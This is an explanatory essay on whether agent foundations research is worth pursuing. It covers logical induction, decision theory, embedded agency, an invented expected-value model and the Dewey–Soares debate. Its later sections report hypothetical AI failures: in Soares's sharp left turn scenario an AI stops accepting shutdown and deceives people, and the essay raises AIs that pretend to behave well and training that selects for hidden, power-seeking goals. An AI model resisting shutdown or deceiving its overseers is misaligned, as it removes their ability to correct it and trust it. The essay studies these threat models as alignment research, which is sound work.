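# How beliefs about alignment difficulty and capability jumps set the value of agent theory

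## What is agent theory, and who disputes its value?

Agent theory is the mathematical and conceptual study of how agents, whether people, animals or machines, reason, hold goals and act. Researchers who pursue it for AI safety call their field agent foundations. People who want to make AI safe disagree sharply about how much this work matters. In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), John Wentworth tried to explain why a cluster of researchers, Wentworth among them, expect no substantive progress until someone answers certain basic questions about agents. In *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked 53 specialists to rate technical research areas by their promise for reducing severe harm from AI. The specialists gave their highest ratings to practical evaluation and monitoring rather than to theory.

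### The terms of the dispute

Alignment, in the loose sense, means getting an AI to do what people intend. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, used a narrower definition: a smarter-than-human system is aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that did much to start the field. Having two senses of the word causes some of the confusion. Dawn Drescher, commenting in June 2026 on *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* by Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026), wrote that people interested in agent foundations usually mean something very sophisticated by alignment, while others mean roughly that the AI tries to act like a well-intentioned person. That is one person's impression, but two researchers who disagree about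 how hard alignment is may mean different things by the word.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, though writers differ on exactly what qualifies. Soares and Fallenstein use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of superintelligence as "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes.

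Most alignment work today is empirical alignment, in which researchers train a model, test it, and correct the problems they find. The largest branch adjusts models by optimising their output. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates this branch's full-time staff at more than 500 and lists most of the industry as its funders.

In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025), the agent theorist Alex Altair describes spending the day reading mathematics books, pacing about, and trying to state and prove theorems. The field studies something in the real world, but its methods are almost entirely mathematical, and Altair has never felt the need to run an experiment. One reader replied that this is what is wrong with the field. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), Altair said that Dovetail, Altair's research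 group, had an average of two full-time staff that year.

### Four problems

The 2014 agenda had three parts: how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify good goals, and how to make an agent that lets its programmers fix their mistakes. Soares and Fallenstein gave most space to the first part, which they called highly reliable agent design (HRAD) and divided into four topics.

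**Logical uncertainty** is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows. For example, a box contains a complicated machine that takes in a ball and sends it out through one of two chutes. Someone who does not know which machine is in the box is uncertain in the ordinary way, which probability theory can handle. Someone who has the full blueprint but cannot work through it is also unsure where the ball will come out. Standard probability theory fails in this second case because it assumes that a reasoner who knows the facts also knows everything that follows from them.

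*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives a shorter example, the question of whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Arithmetic determines the answer, so an ideal reasoner would be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A person who has not done the calculation would sensibly say one chance in ten. MIRI's *Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that gives every statement in a formal language a probability and refines it over time. If the far digits of pi are hard to predict, the algorithm learns to put the chance of a 7 at about 10 percent. Its standard of good reasoning treats the probabilities as market prices. Very roughly, no trader with an efficient (polynomial-time) strategy and a limited tolerance for loss should be able to make unlimited profits by betting against them.

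**Decision theory.** In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose a computer program plays against an exact copy of itself. Neither can influence the other, but because they run the same code, they must either both cooperate or both defect. A program that reasons only about cause and effect treats its opponent's move as fixed, calculates that defecting scores higher, and defects. Its copy does the same, so both score lower than if they had cooperated.

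Soares and Fallenstein consider this a mistake and want a general rule for finding the best action without making it. Such a rule has to define what counts as a copy. For example, it has to specify whether to count the same algorithm in another programming language, or an opponent that makes the same choice only 98 percent of the time.

An AI might design another AI smarter than itself, or rewrite its own code, and would then have to reason about a more capable successor. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an artificial general that must run an entire war. Existing tools for checking programs could establish that the drone obeys its rules of engagement. The general is harder to check because its designer cannot work out in advance what it would do in every situation. A designer who could do that would already be as clever as the general. Reasoning under this limitation is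 called Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge.

An agent that relies on formal logic cannot vouch for a successor built on the same logical system by arguing that its own reasoning is sound and the successor reasons the same way. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent cannot use the system to prove that its own reasoning is sound.

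*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts an agent outside the world it models with one inside it. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through a screen and acts on it only through a controller, he can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. There is already a good theory of agents like Alexei, called AIXI, a mathematical ideal devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is not itself computable, so it could never be part of any environment it considers. The second agent, Emmy, lives inside the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world and cannot store a complete model of it, and her own choices are among the facts she has to reason about.

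Even a trivial choice can then go wrong. Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about the money. It knows its own program and decides by searching for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it proves that the $5 brings more, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. Now suppose it proved the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". It would take the $5, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem (1955), a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

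Academic research on this problem continues. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to prove that AIXI fails in the commonly alleged ways when it has to model a world that includes itself. They focus on a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

### Agent theory is not a search for safety proofs

Although agent theory uses a lot of logic, some of its best-known advocates reject the aim of proving an AI safe before anyone switches it on. Nate Soares, writing in 2022 as head of MIRI, called trying to get provable safety guarantees for AGI "silly". He was willing to call an AGI "safe" if it had less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

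The 2014 agenda helped create the misunderstanding. In it, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that testing plus a gut feeling was not enough, and asked for a formal understanding of why a system should behave well. But they split that understanding into two parts. The first, knowing why a particular system will solve its problem, has to wait until the system exists. The second is knowing precisely what the problem is, and they thought theorists could work on that immediately.

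Advocates of agent theory used computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution, which was to lay out the possible moves and replies as a branching tree and work backwards from the ends. Nobody can build the full tree for chess, so Shannon's solution was not a practical program and did not guarantee wins, but it helped engineers understand what their shortcuts were approximating.

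Alex Zhu, in *My take on agent foundations* (2018), corrects a related error, the idea that theorists want to assemble an AI from a decision theory module, a logical induction module and so on. Critics had complained that the logical induction algorithm needs far too much computation to use. Zhu thinks its main purpose is to show that the standard of reasoning behind it can be met at all. Zhu did hope that such standards would let people verify properties of real systems, including ones built from neural networks, but wrote elsewhere that year that complete certainty is impossible and that nobody is trying to get it. A reply beneath the essay put less weight on verification. It compared AI developers to people building a space rocket before anyone has worked out calculus or orbital mechanics, and said that they lack an understanding of what they are doing and that a machine-checked proof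 is secondary.

Some researchers do want guarantees, but Arb Research lists them under a separate heading, guaranteed-safe AI. They plan to have an AI produce code or control systems that provably meet a formal safety specification. Objections to that plan do not automatically apply to agent theory.

### Three claims about value

Someone who calls agent theory valuable may mean only that its results would help people align an AI. They may instead mean that it deserves more money or researchers, or that it matters more than any other alignment research. People often argue against one of these claims as if it were another.

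Useful research can still be a poor use of the next dollar if that dollar would do more elsewhere. But a funder who gives theory only a one in ten chance of ever helping might reasonably fund a third researcher at Dovetail rather than one more in a branch that already employs 500, because so few people work on theory.

The survey by O'Brien and colleagues is relevant to where extra money should go. Respondents rated each research area on its importance and its tractability, meaning whether about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The survey ranks areas by the product of the two average ratings, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge puts slow research at a disadvantage. The top-ranked area's position is also based on only three ratings of importance and four of tractability. The ranking is modest evidence about near-term spending and very little evidence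 about whether alignment will eventually need a theory of agents.

Altair's essay shows how easily the claims can be confused. Altair describes agent foundations both as a type of research "we have to do to get a good future" and as one of the "million different jobs" that AI safety needs done. These statements are compatible, since research can be necessary without being sufficient or even the most urgent. But a reader who notices only the first will think Altair is dismissing everyone else's work, although Altair says plainly that experiments on existing models are useful for other questions.

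### Theory-first researchers and gradualists

People disagree most about the claim about priority. Theory-first researchers think alignment will probably fail unless agent theory advances first. Wentworth argues for this view in his essay, and Soares and Fallenstein came close to it when they wrote that aligned systems have theoretical prerequisites that misaligned ones lack. Someone can hold this view without thinking the problem is nearly insoluble. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's skills carry over to new domains but its alignment does not, yet he still describes alignment as a normal problem of mastering a scientific field. He blames the poor outlook largely on how few people work on the hard parts.

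Gradualists expect progress to be smooth enough that people can correct alignment methods along the way, and they put most of their hope in empirical alignment. One of the first assumptions Arb Research lists behind the work of those 500 people is that "things are generally smooth".

Both names describe tendencies, and many researchers fall somewhere between them or change their emphasis over time. MIRI, the institute most closely associated with agent foundations, changed its own emphasis years before it turned mainly to policy and public communication. In July 2016, its *New paper* (2016) announced a second research agenda, on aligning advanced machine-learning systems. MIRI planned to split its research time about equally between the new agenda and the old one.

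## How do beliefs about AI's future set the value of theory?

The value of agent theory depends partly on how the future of AI turns out. The theory adds little if ordinary methods would have aligned AI anyway, or if the problem is so hard that nobody will finish the theory in time. A simple model shows how these possibilities combine, and why people who agree about the research itself can still value it very differently.

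### A simple model

Call each way the future might go a "world". In any one world, the gain from extra work on theory is

gain = n × f × u

where n is the chance that other methods fail to align AI, f is the chance that the added work yields the theory in time, and u is the chance that developers use the theory and it suffices. The gain is the amount by which the extra work raises the chance of success. The chances multiply because the work makes no difference unless all three things happen. Strictly, f is the chance of finishing the theory given that other methods fail, and u is the chance that it works given both. If other methods tend to fail in the same futures in which time is short, for example, f has to be the lower figure that applies when time is short.

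Nobody knows which world is coming, so the total value is the gain in each world, weighted by that world's probability and added up.

The numbers in this example are invented. In the gradual world, capabilities grow smoothly and developers can usually fix problems as they appear. In the sharp but solvable world, a capability jump defeats most ordinary methods, but theorists have a fair chance of finishing in time. In the sharp and out-of-reach world, the jump also happens, but the theory is too hard to finish or there is too little time. The last three columns give the probabilities that three people assign to these worlds.

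| World | n | f | u | Gain | Gradualist | Theory-first researcher | Extreme pessimist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradual | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Sharp but solvable | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.08 |
| Sharp and out of reach | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| **Total value of theory** | | | | | **0.022** | **0.064** | **0.009** |

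For the gradualist, the sum is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.09 + 0.05 × 0.002, or about 0.022, so the extra work raises the chance of a good outcome by roughly two percentage points.

Although these three people agree on every n, f and u and disagree only about which world they are in, the theory-first researcher values the work three times as highly as the gradualist and seven times as highly as the extreme pessimist.

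The value of theory first rises with pessimism, then falls. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the gradual world to the sharp but solvable one adds 0.008 to the total. Moving those ten points on to the out-of-reach world subtracts slightly more. The value falls because n, the probability that other methods fail, cannot exceed 1, while f and u can drop almost to zero. Once n reaches 0.9, more pessimism about other methods can raise the gain by at most a ninth. In the example, n rises by a tenth between the two sharp worlds, f falls to a twentieth of its value, and the gain shrinks about 45-fold.

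The gradualist gives the sharp but solvable world a probability of only 15 percent, yet more than 60 percent of their total comes from it. A gradualist who considers only the future they expect will therefore underestimate theory's value. Their total is also sensitive to that probability, and would fall by more than a third if they moved ten of the fifteen percentage points to the gradual world.

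The gradualist and the theory-first researcher give different odds of a capability jump, but here that makes only a threefold difference to how much they value agent theory. Some people think agent theory is the only research that matters and others would barely fund it. That gap is much larger, so they probably disagree about n, f or u as well.

### The same reasoning in practice

In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord of the Global Priorities Project argued that safety researchers should generally aim their work at fast takeoff, even if they would prefer a slow one. In a slow takeoff, they expected the danger to become obvious and society to respond, perhaps with hundreds of times as much safety work as researchers had done before, so one more early paper would hardly matter. In a fast takeoff, there would be much less work in total, so each addition would matter more. In the model, a slow takeoff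 lowers n because so many other people are working on the problem.

A reader asked whether this advice depended on how likely success was in each scenario, which is the worry about the out-of-reach world. The reply was that it did, but that the adjustment should be modest because none of the arguments about how hard the problem is seemed very robust. That is a reasonable answer for someone who is unsure, but it would not persuade someone who already puts 90 percent probability on the out-of-reach world.

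Tobias Baumann's *Strategic implications of AI scenarios*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to reduce suffering, considers more scenarios. Baumann thought the value of technical work depends on whether controlling a superintelligent AI is the central problem, how much technical work others will do anyway, and how clearly anyone can foresee what advanced AI will look like. The first two mostly affect n, and the last affects u because researchers who picture the wrong kind of AI may solve the wrong problem. Baumann leaned towards expecting a slow takeoff and an AI that resembles an economy more than a single agent, and was therefore mildly sceptical that technical work on control was the best way to shape AI.

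Baumann also saw the possibility that advanced AI will arrive soon as a reason for technical work, because fewer people will have worked on safety by then. For agent theory, an early arrival raises n but also lowers f, because it leaves less time to finish the theory.

The AI company Anthropic applied a similar scheme to safety research as a whole in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It divided the future into optimistic scenarios, where existing techniques are already largely sufficient; intermediate ones, where success takes a large scientific and engineering effort; and pessimistic ones, where the problem is essentially unsolvable. Anthropic expected research to have the most effect in the intermediate scenarios, so here too the effect rises and then falls as the problem gets harder. In the pessimistic scenarios, it expected research to have little effect on the risk and to serve mainly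 to gather evidence of the danger and warn others.

Christopher Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, said in 2023 that views within the company averaged out to a nearly even spread over these possibilities, which would put about a third on the pessimistic ones. Olah called such odds "absolutely terrifying", but still thought the most efficient work at the time was on the easier worlds, where it might raise the chance of success from, say, 20 to 30 percent.

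Olah thus uses the same kind of arithmetic as Cotton-Barratt and Ord but reaches the opposite advice. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect the easier worlds to attract plenty of work without them. Olah thinks extra work helps most in those worlds, partly because researchers can try the obvious methods and learn from what happens. The model shows that they disagree about how much one more researcher changes in each world, but it cannot settle who is right.

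A high n is not enough to make a case for agent theory. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a November 2025 essay adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, describes current models as pretty well aligned, but its author still worries a great deal about later ones. The author's greatest worry is that training AI on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, will select for systems that seek power and hide their goals. In early 2024 the author put the chance of this becoming a catastrophic problem at 20 to 25 percent, and in late 2025 still thought it the most concerning threat. The essay's remedies include inspecting models' internal workings, deliberately building misaligned models to study, and getting AI to help with oversight, but not agent theory. The "other methods" in n include methods that researchers have yet to develop, and someone who is hopeful about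 those can take the danger seriously and still give theory a low value.

### What the model leaves out

The model gives the value of theory but not of the alternatives. Suppose the same money, spent on empirical alignment, would cut the chance of failure in the gradual world from 0.1 to 0.05 and do nothing in the other two. The gradualist would value that at 0.04, nearly twice the 0.022 for theory. The theory-first researcher would value it at 0.005, against 0.064 for theory. Given their beliefs, the gradualist would be right to fund empirical work and the theory-first researcher would be right to fund theory. With these made-up numbers, even the extreme pessimist prefers theory to empirical work, but both values are so small that slowing AI down may look better than either.

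The model also holds the probabilities of the worlds fixed, although people can change them. Cotton-Barratt and Ord made this point about their own advice. They thought it reasonable to assume a fast takeoff when choosing a technical problem, but a mistake when choosing a strategy, because the strategy might make a fast takeoff more or less likely. For example, publicising how powerful a self-improving AI could be might encourage somebody to build one.

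The model also leaves out the possibility that theory does harm. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) discusses the objection that a better understanding of agents could help people build more capable AI sooner, leaving less time for alignment. It reports that Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to decision theory, cited this as a reason for giving up research on the subject. If the objection is right, the gain from theory should be negative in some worlds.

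Finally, under u, a theory is either sufficient or useless. In practice, a half-finished theory might help engineers design a better test or show that a popular method cannot work. The model leaves out this help, although Rice and Manheim treat it as a separate argument for HRAD and the easiest one to defend.

### Dewey's assessment for Open Philanthropy

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published an unusually explicit estimate of the value of HRAD. He had spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had also asked four technical advisers and eight outside academics to help assess five of MIRI's recent results. After that review, it decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and instead gave $500,000, despite strong reservations.

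The review contains some evidence about f. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. If that was the usual pace, a mature theory was a long way off. But the review was a weak test of the pace of the research, because the sample favoured newer staff, at the funder's request, and MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress.

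Dewey found it hard to get a crisp statement of why MIRI thought HRAD so important, and reconstructed the argument with Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and with many plausible systems people will be unable to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI should reason and make decisions, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
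3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. So without such a description, designers will probably make enough mistakes to cause a catastrophe.

All of this is an argument that n is high. It provides very little evidence about whether researchers can find the description in time, or whether it would fit the systems companies actually build. The case for those two claims relies on the record of basic science. Dewey mentioned Faraday, Maxwell, Einstein, Nash and Turing, whose work started from puzzles that existing explanations did not resolve and proved important in ways few could have predicted.

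Dewey agreed that existing formal theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying, that some systems would reach a point after which nobody could intervene, and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he doubted that HRAD would provide the understanding people needed. His rough credences fit the model as follows.

| Credence | Claim | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | HRAD will apply to advanced AI systems | Part of u |
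| 20% | Mature HRAD would significantly help, if people did little other alignment research | u, with f set to 1 and n near 1 |
| 75% | Learning to reason from humans is more promising than HRAD | Mostly n |
| 10% | Mature HRAD would significantly help, allowing for other research | n × u, with f set to 1 |

The 25 percent reflects a lack of precedents. Dewey could find no case in which anyone had used a complete formal description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one. AIXI was the obvious candidate. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told Dewey it inspired their work, but this is much weaker evidence than MIRI's argument requires. Engineers would also have to approximate any such theory to run it, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. A formal description can also be true without being useful. One might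 call a neural network that predicts its next input a rough version of the ideal predictor inside AIXI and still learn nothing about how the network works or fails.

Much of that 25 percent came from the possibility that advanced AI would not resemble the AI of 2017. Open Philanthropy's advisers had likewise agreed that HRAD was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. It has since become less likely that advanced AI will differ greatly from the AI of 2017. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* discusses only threats that come from large neural networks and the ways companies train them. By Dewey's reasoning, the 25 percent should now be lower, unless the theory is general enough to cover such systems too. At least one early contributor to agent foundations doubts that it is. Commenting on *What just happened*, an August 2026 retrospective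 on alignment, this contributor described the field as extremely fun mathematics and philosophy without much connection to aligning the AIs that companies are now developing.

Dewey lowered the estimate further, to 20 percent, because HRAD had so few strong advocates among AI researchers. He considered whether only poor communication explained this, since philosophers had also largely ignored MIRI's work on decision theory, which he thought was a significant advance. But a few philosophers who had studied the decision theory work closely had vouched for it, and he had no comparable support for HRAD.

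He got something like it within months. A machine-learning researcher whom the funder's advisers rated as outstanding wrote a very positive review of logical induction, the only result in the 2016 sample that no outside academic had reviewed. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) links the funder's better opinion of its technical work to that result. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), the new grant was $3.75 million over three years. The funder remained sceptical, but now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had since funded several other groups.

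### Why Dewey halved the estimate

The drop from 20 to 10 percent came from an alternative to HRAD called "learning to reason from humans", which meant training an AI to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval. Dewey took the idea mainly from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Such a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorse. It also would not need a perfect grasp of human values. Christiano argued that even a vague understanding of people is enough to know that they would not approve of being killed, and that an AI that starts out roughly right will ask its users what to do rather than manipulate them, which gives them a chance to correct its remaining mistakes.

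Dewey also expected that if a lack of HRAD-style understanding did cause serious problems, some would show up early, in weaker systems, where researchers could notice them and turn to theory. He did not think this was guaranteed, because an AI might behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, leaving no early failure to learn from.

Dewey did not get from 20 percent to 10 by multiplying his credences. The 75 percent is his credence in a comparison between two approaches whose prospects are linked. One of his reasons for not going above 75 was that parts of HRAD might prove necessary for learning from humans to be reliable. If the 75 percent were instead the chance that other methods would succeed, it would have cut the 20 percent to 5.

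One commenter objected that Christiano's approach might look more promising only because fewer people had tried to find flaws in it. Christiano agreed that this was a fair point, but said that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise and that MIRI's approach would eventually run into many of the same problems. He put the chance that his approach could work at around 50 percent, and described MIRI's view on whether it could work as "obviously not". Rob Bensinger, of MIRI, broadly accepted that description.

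This disagreement about n is large, but Dewey's own figures suggest that it isn't the main one, although he suspected it might be. He gave mature HRAD only a 20 percent chance of significantly helping even if there were hardly any other alignment research. Fully accepting MIRI's view of the alternatives would therefore only have doubled his estimate. Any larger difference has to come from u or f.

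Dewey gave no figure for f. He assumed in all his estimates that HRAD had already reached a high level of maturity, so the value of funding more of it must be lower than 10 percent. If f were 0.2, as in two of the worlds in the invented example, the result would be 0.02, about equal to the gradualist's total.

Dewey did not treat his 10 percent estimate as a reason to stop work on HRAD. He thought HRAD was less useful than other research for bringing machine-learning experts into AI safety, but few other funders would support it, and MIRI could readily use more money. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size to keep testing whether its approach could work, and was ambivalent about expanding it. One reader, whose own estimate was higher, thought the stakes were large enough that even 10 percent would justify employing as many people on HRAD as were available. Dewey was instead considering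 what else Open Philanthropy could support.

### Soares's reply

Nate Soares called the reconstruction a decent summary but changed the third premise. He argued that many choices that seem small early in a design can make the resulting system extremely hard to align, but he did not think that any minor flaw would be catastrophic. He compared such choices to an early-1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security holes decades later.

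Soares also expected most failures to be visible. He thought a careful team that failed would most likely either be unable to build AGI at all, or see that its system was misaligned and not know how to fix it in any reasonable time. This makes n easier to defend, because it no longer requires a hidden flaw that everyone misses. It also weakens Dewey's hope that early failures would prompt researchers to develop whatever theory they lacked, since they might see the failure and still not have time to develop the theory.

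On u, Soares conceded that nobody had used a complete formal description to fix an AI system, but he thought this was the wrong test. AIXI had little influence because it mostly combined ideas that researchers were already using. The basic theories of Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better precedents, since they helped people choose the right tools and judge their progress. Bayesian probability is useful in machine learning even though few practical systems follow it exactly, and Soares expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way. This lowers the bar for u considerably, but it also makes the claim harder to check, since almost any theory could be said to help in this loose sense.

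Dewey asked which failures HRAD was supposed to prevent. A follow-up, which Rice and Manheim attribute to Soares, listed several that MIRI thought predictable. For example, an AI might have an incentive to mislead its programmers, or might pursue a goal that matches the intended one while the AI is weak but diverges from it as the AI grows more capable. MIRI expected a better general understanding of AI systems to help with many of these failures at once, and did not claim that each open problem in HRAD corresponded to one of them.

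Neither Dewey nor Soares gave separate estimates for a fast and a slow takeoff. In the same discussion, Baumann suggested that HRAD looks better if takeoff is fast, because people might then have only one chance and need to get almost everything right. Dewey did not accept that this favoured HRAD. With only one chance, he preferred to build an AI that would let people correct it, and he worried that trying to solve everything formally in advance would be riskier.

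## Why would a sudden capability jump favour theory?

Someone can expect a sudden capability jump without thinking that agent theory is the right response. Dewey, for example, took the prospect of a single chance at alignment as a reason to build an AI that people can correct. Anyone arguing for theory has to explain both why a jump would make ordinary alignment methods fail and why theory would do better. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), which introduced the sharp left turn, Soares explained why he thinks ordinary methods would fail but said much less about why theory would succeed.

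### The sharp left turn

Soares expects some team to eventually train an AI whose skills carry over so far beyond its training that it can master physics, bioengineering and psychology. The AI wouldn't need to be trained for its most dangerous feats, just as humans reached the Moon although evolution never selected anyone for building rockets. He predicts that its alignment would fail at the same time, because it had been shallow all along.

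Soares argues that very different tasks teach an AI much the same general lessons, because they all reward accurate beliefs and useful ways of thinking. He thinks these lessons share a simple logical structure, just as the laws of arithmetic lie behind countless facts about sharing out apples. Training for almost any kind of competence will therefore, in his view, push a system towards the same way of thinking. He calls this way of thinking an attractor well, because a system that gets near it tends to slide in.

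The system's goal is, in his phrase, a "free parameter". Good thinking helps with nearly any goal, so learning to think well does not pull a system towards one goal rather than another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the same point in terms of feedback, in a passage that Steven Byrnes quotes in full in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. Training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they make its predictions fail, but it does not correct a goal that matches the intended one in every test and differs elsewhere, because that goal causes no failures during training.

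Growing competence then works against the restraints that designers have trained in. Suppose an AI has learned to accept being switched off. As it gets better at planning, it can work out that it will achieve less of whatever it wants once it is off. Soares expects this reasoning to override the training. *Sharp Left Turn*, an essay that retells the argument for neural networks, describes how this might happen. Early in training, the network is a jumble of algorithms and rules of thumb that together roughly serve some goals. Training strengthens the algorithms and rules that help most with the task, which tend to be those that pursue long-term goals more effectively.

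Soares illustrates this with a fictional company called OpenMind. It trains AI systems in many video games and simulated worlds, and finds it easy to make them pursue an objective described in English. It teaches them to let certain characters remove them from a game, so that they will accept shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in *Minecraft*, so that they will have little impact on the world. The systems learn to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. OpenMind concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system takes the sharp left turn. It still follows its training not to persuade itself that bad situations are unlikely, because that is part of thinking accurately. But its shutdown training stops working, and it starts to avoid shutdown and to deceive people where deception is useful.

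Until the sharp left turn, OpenMind sees the same things it would see if alignment were easy. Soares admits that this makes his view inconvenient to test. He said in advance that he would not count a language model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against it. A technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. He did not specify the thresholds, so nobody can tell whether AI has since passed them.

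Soares uses two imaginary tasks to show what he thinks researchers cannot yet do. In the strawberry task, which comes from Yudkowsky, an AI has to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, and then do nothing else. Copying cells takes great capability. Making strawberries rather than something else shows that people can direct the system, and stopping afterwards suggests that it is corrigible, meaning that it accepts limits and correction. In the diamond task, the AI has to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This is easier because the AI never has to stop and diamond is simple to define as carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice. Soares thinks that nobody knows how to make an AI do even this. Researchers could train an AI to make diamond-like things in many settings, but he expects it to do something else after the jump in capability. He therefore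 considers it harder to direct an AI towards any chosen goal than to choose the goal.

A sudden capability jump does not require recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to be more capable. Soares agrees that a sharp left turn could happen that way, but points out that humans surpass other animals without being able to rewrite their own minds. Soares and Bensinger, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, add that the first general AI may be so messy inside that it might work out how to build deadly nanotechnology before it could understand its own workings.

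Soares asserts the jump with little argument. Some people object that a larger organisation, such as a government, would already have a slightly weaker AI and could keep any single system in check. He replies that humans broke sharply from the trend among other species, mentions several counterarguments to that comparison, and declines to pursue them.

### From the jump to theory

Suppose Soares is right. The case for agent theory then needs five premises:

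1. At some point an AI's capabilities will generalise far beyond its training.
2. Its alignment will not generalise with them.
3. Developers will then have no good reason to trust methods that they tuned on weaker systems.
4. A theory of how any agent reasons and pursues goals would still describe the system after the jump.
5. Researchers can find such a theory, in a usable form, before the jump.

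Premises 1 to 3, like the argument Dewey reconstructed, show only that ordinary methods are likely to fail (a high n). Someone who accepts them but doubts that a theory would fit, or that anyone can find it in time, has reason to avoid the jump rather than to do theory.

Byrnes gives a more detailed account than Soares of why capabilities might generalise so far. He divides discovery into generating ideas, selecting the ones that make sense, and building on them. The same procedure works for seventeenth-century physics and twenty-first-century biotechnology, so a system that can do all three can go well beyond what anyone taught it. When Byrnes wrote, he thought public AI models could not do this to any significant degree, partly because they did not permanently discard ideas they rejected. He did not think success in formal mathematics would show that they could, because software can check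 every step of a formal proof, but nothing comparable can check a military strategy or a plan for running a business.

Whether alignment would fail to follow is a separate dispute, largely over how far human evolution is a fair guide. If it does fail, developers would have good reason to stop trusting the old methods, even though those methods might still work. A method's record on weaker systems is evidence about the next system only if the two are alike in the ways that matter. Soares also expects many of the gains in a jump to come from outside training, just as most human know-how comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes. An AI might improve by keeping notes and building on its own discoveries. Its developers would then have no training step at which to reward good behaviour along with the new skill.

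### Would a theory still fit?

Agent theory is safer from this problem only if it does not depend on features of the weaker systems. Altair compares agent theory to the theory of computation in *Agent foundations*. Once mathematicians had a good definition of computation, they could prove what computers can and cannot do without checking each new machine, because the results do not depend on what the machine is made of. In a footnote to a follow-up essay, Soares comes closest to applying this idea to a capability jump. He wrote that if certain theorists succeeded, he would expect to understand better how to aim minds in general, even ones that had taken a sharp left turn.

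The hope depends on the attractor well, the idea that capable minds all converge on the same lawful way of reasoning. If they do, a theory of lawful reasoning will describe them whatever they are made of, but otherwise it may describe an ideal that no dangerous AI resembles.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves the kind of result this argument depends on. It shows that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it can achieve a sufficiently varied set of simple goals, such as steering the environment into a given state, without falling too far short of the best possible performance. Someone who knows the agent's goals and how it acts can extract this model. The proof assumes that the agent can observe its environment fully. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result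 to agents that cannot, and to environments with randomness.

But the theorem takes the agent's goals as given, so theorists cannot use it to predict which goals an AI will have after a jump, or whether the AI will let people correct them. Soares's own argument suggests that this gap will be hard to fill. If competent minds converge on how to think but not on what to want, theorists can use that convergence mainly to predict how an AI will think, while alignment is mostly concerned with what it will want. Agent theory would still have to explain how a mind represents its goals, and how someone could set them and keep them fixed while the rest of the mind changes.

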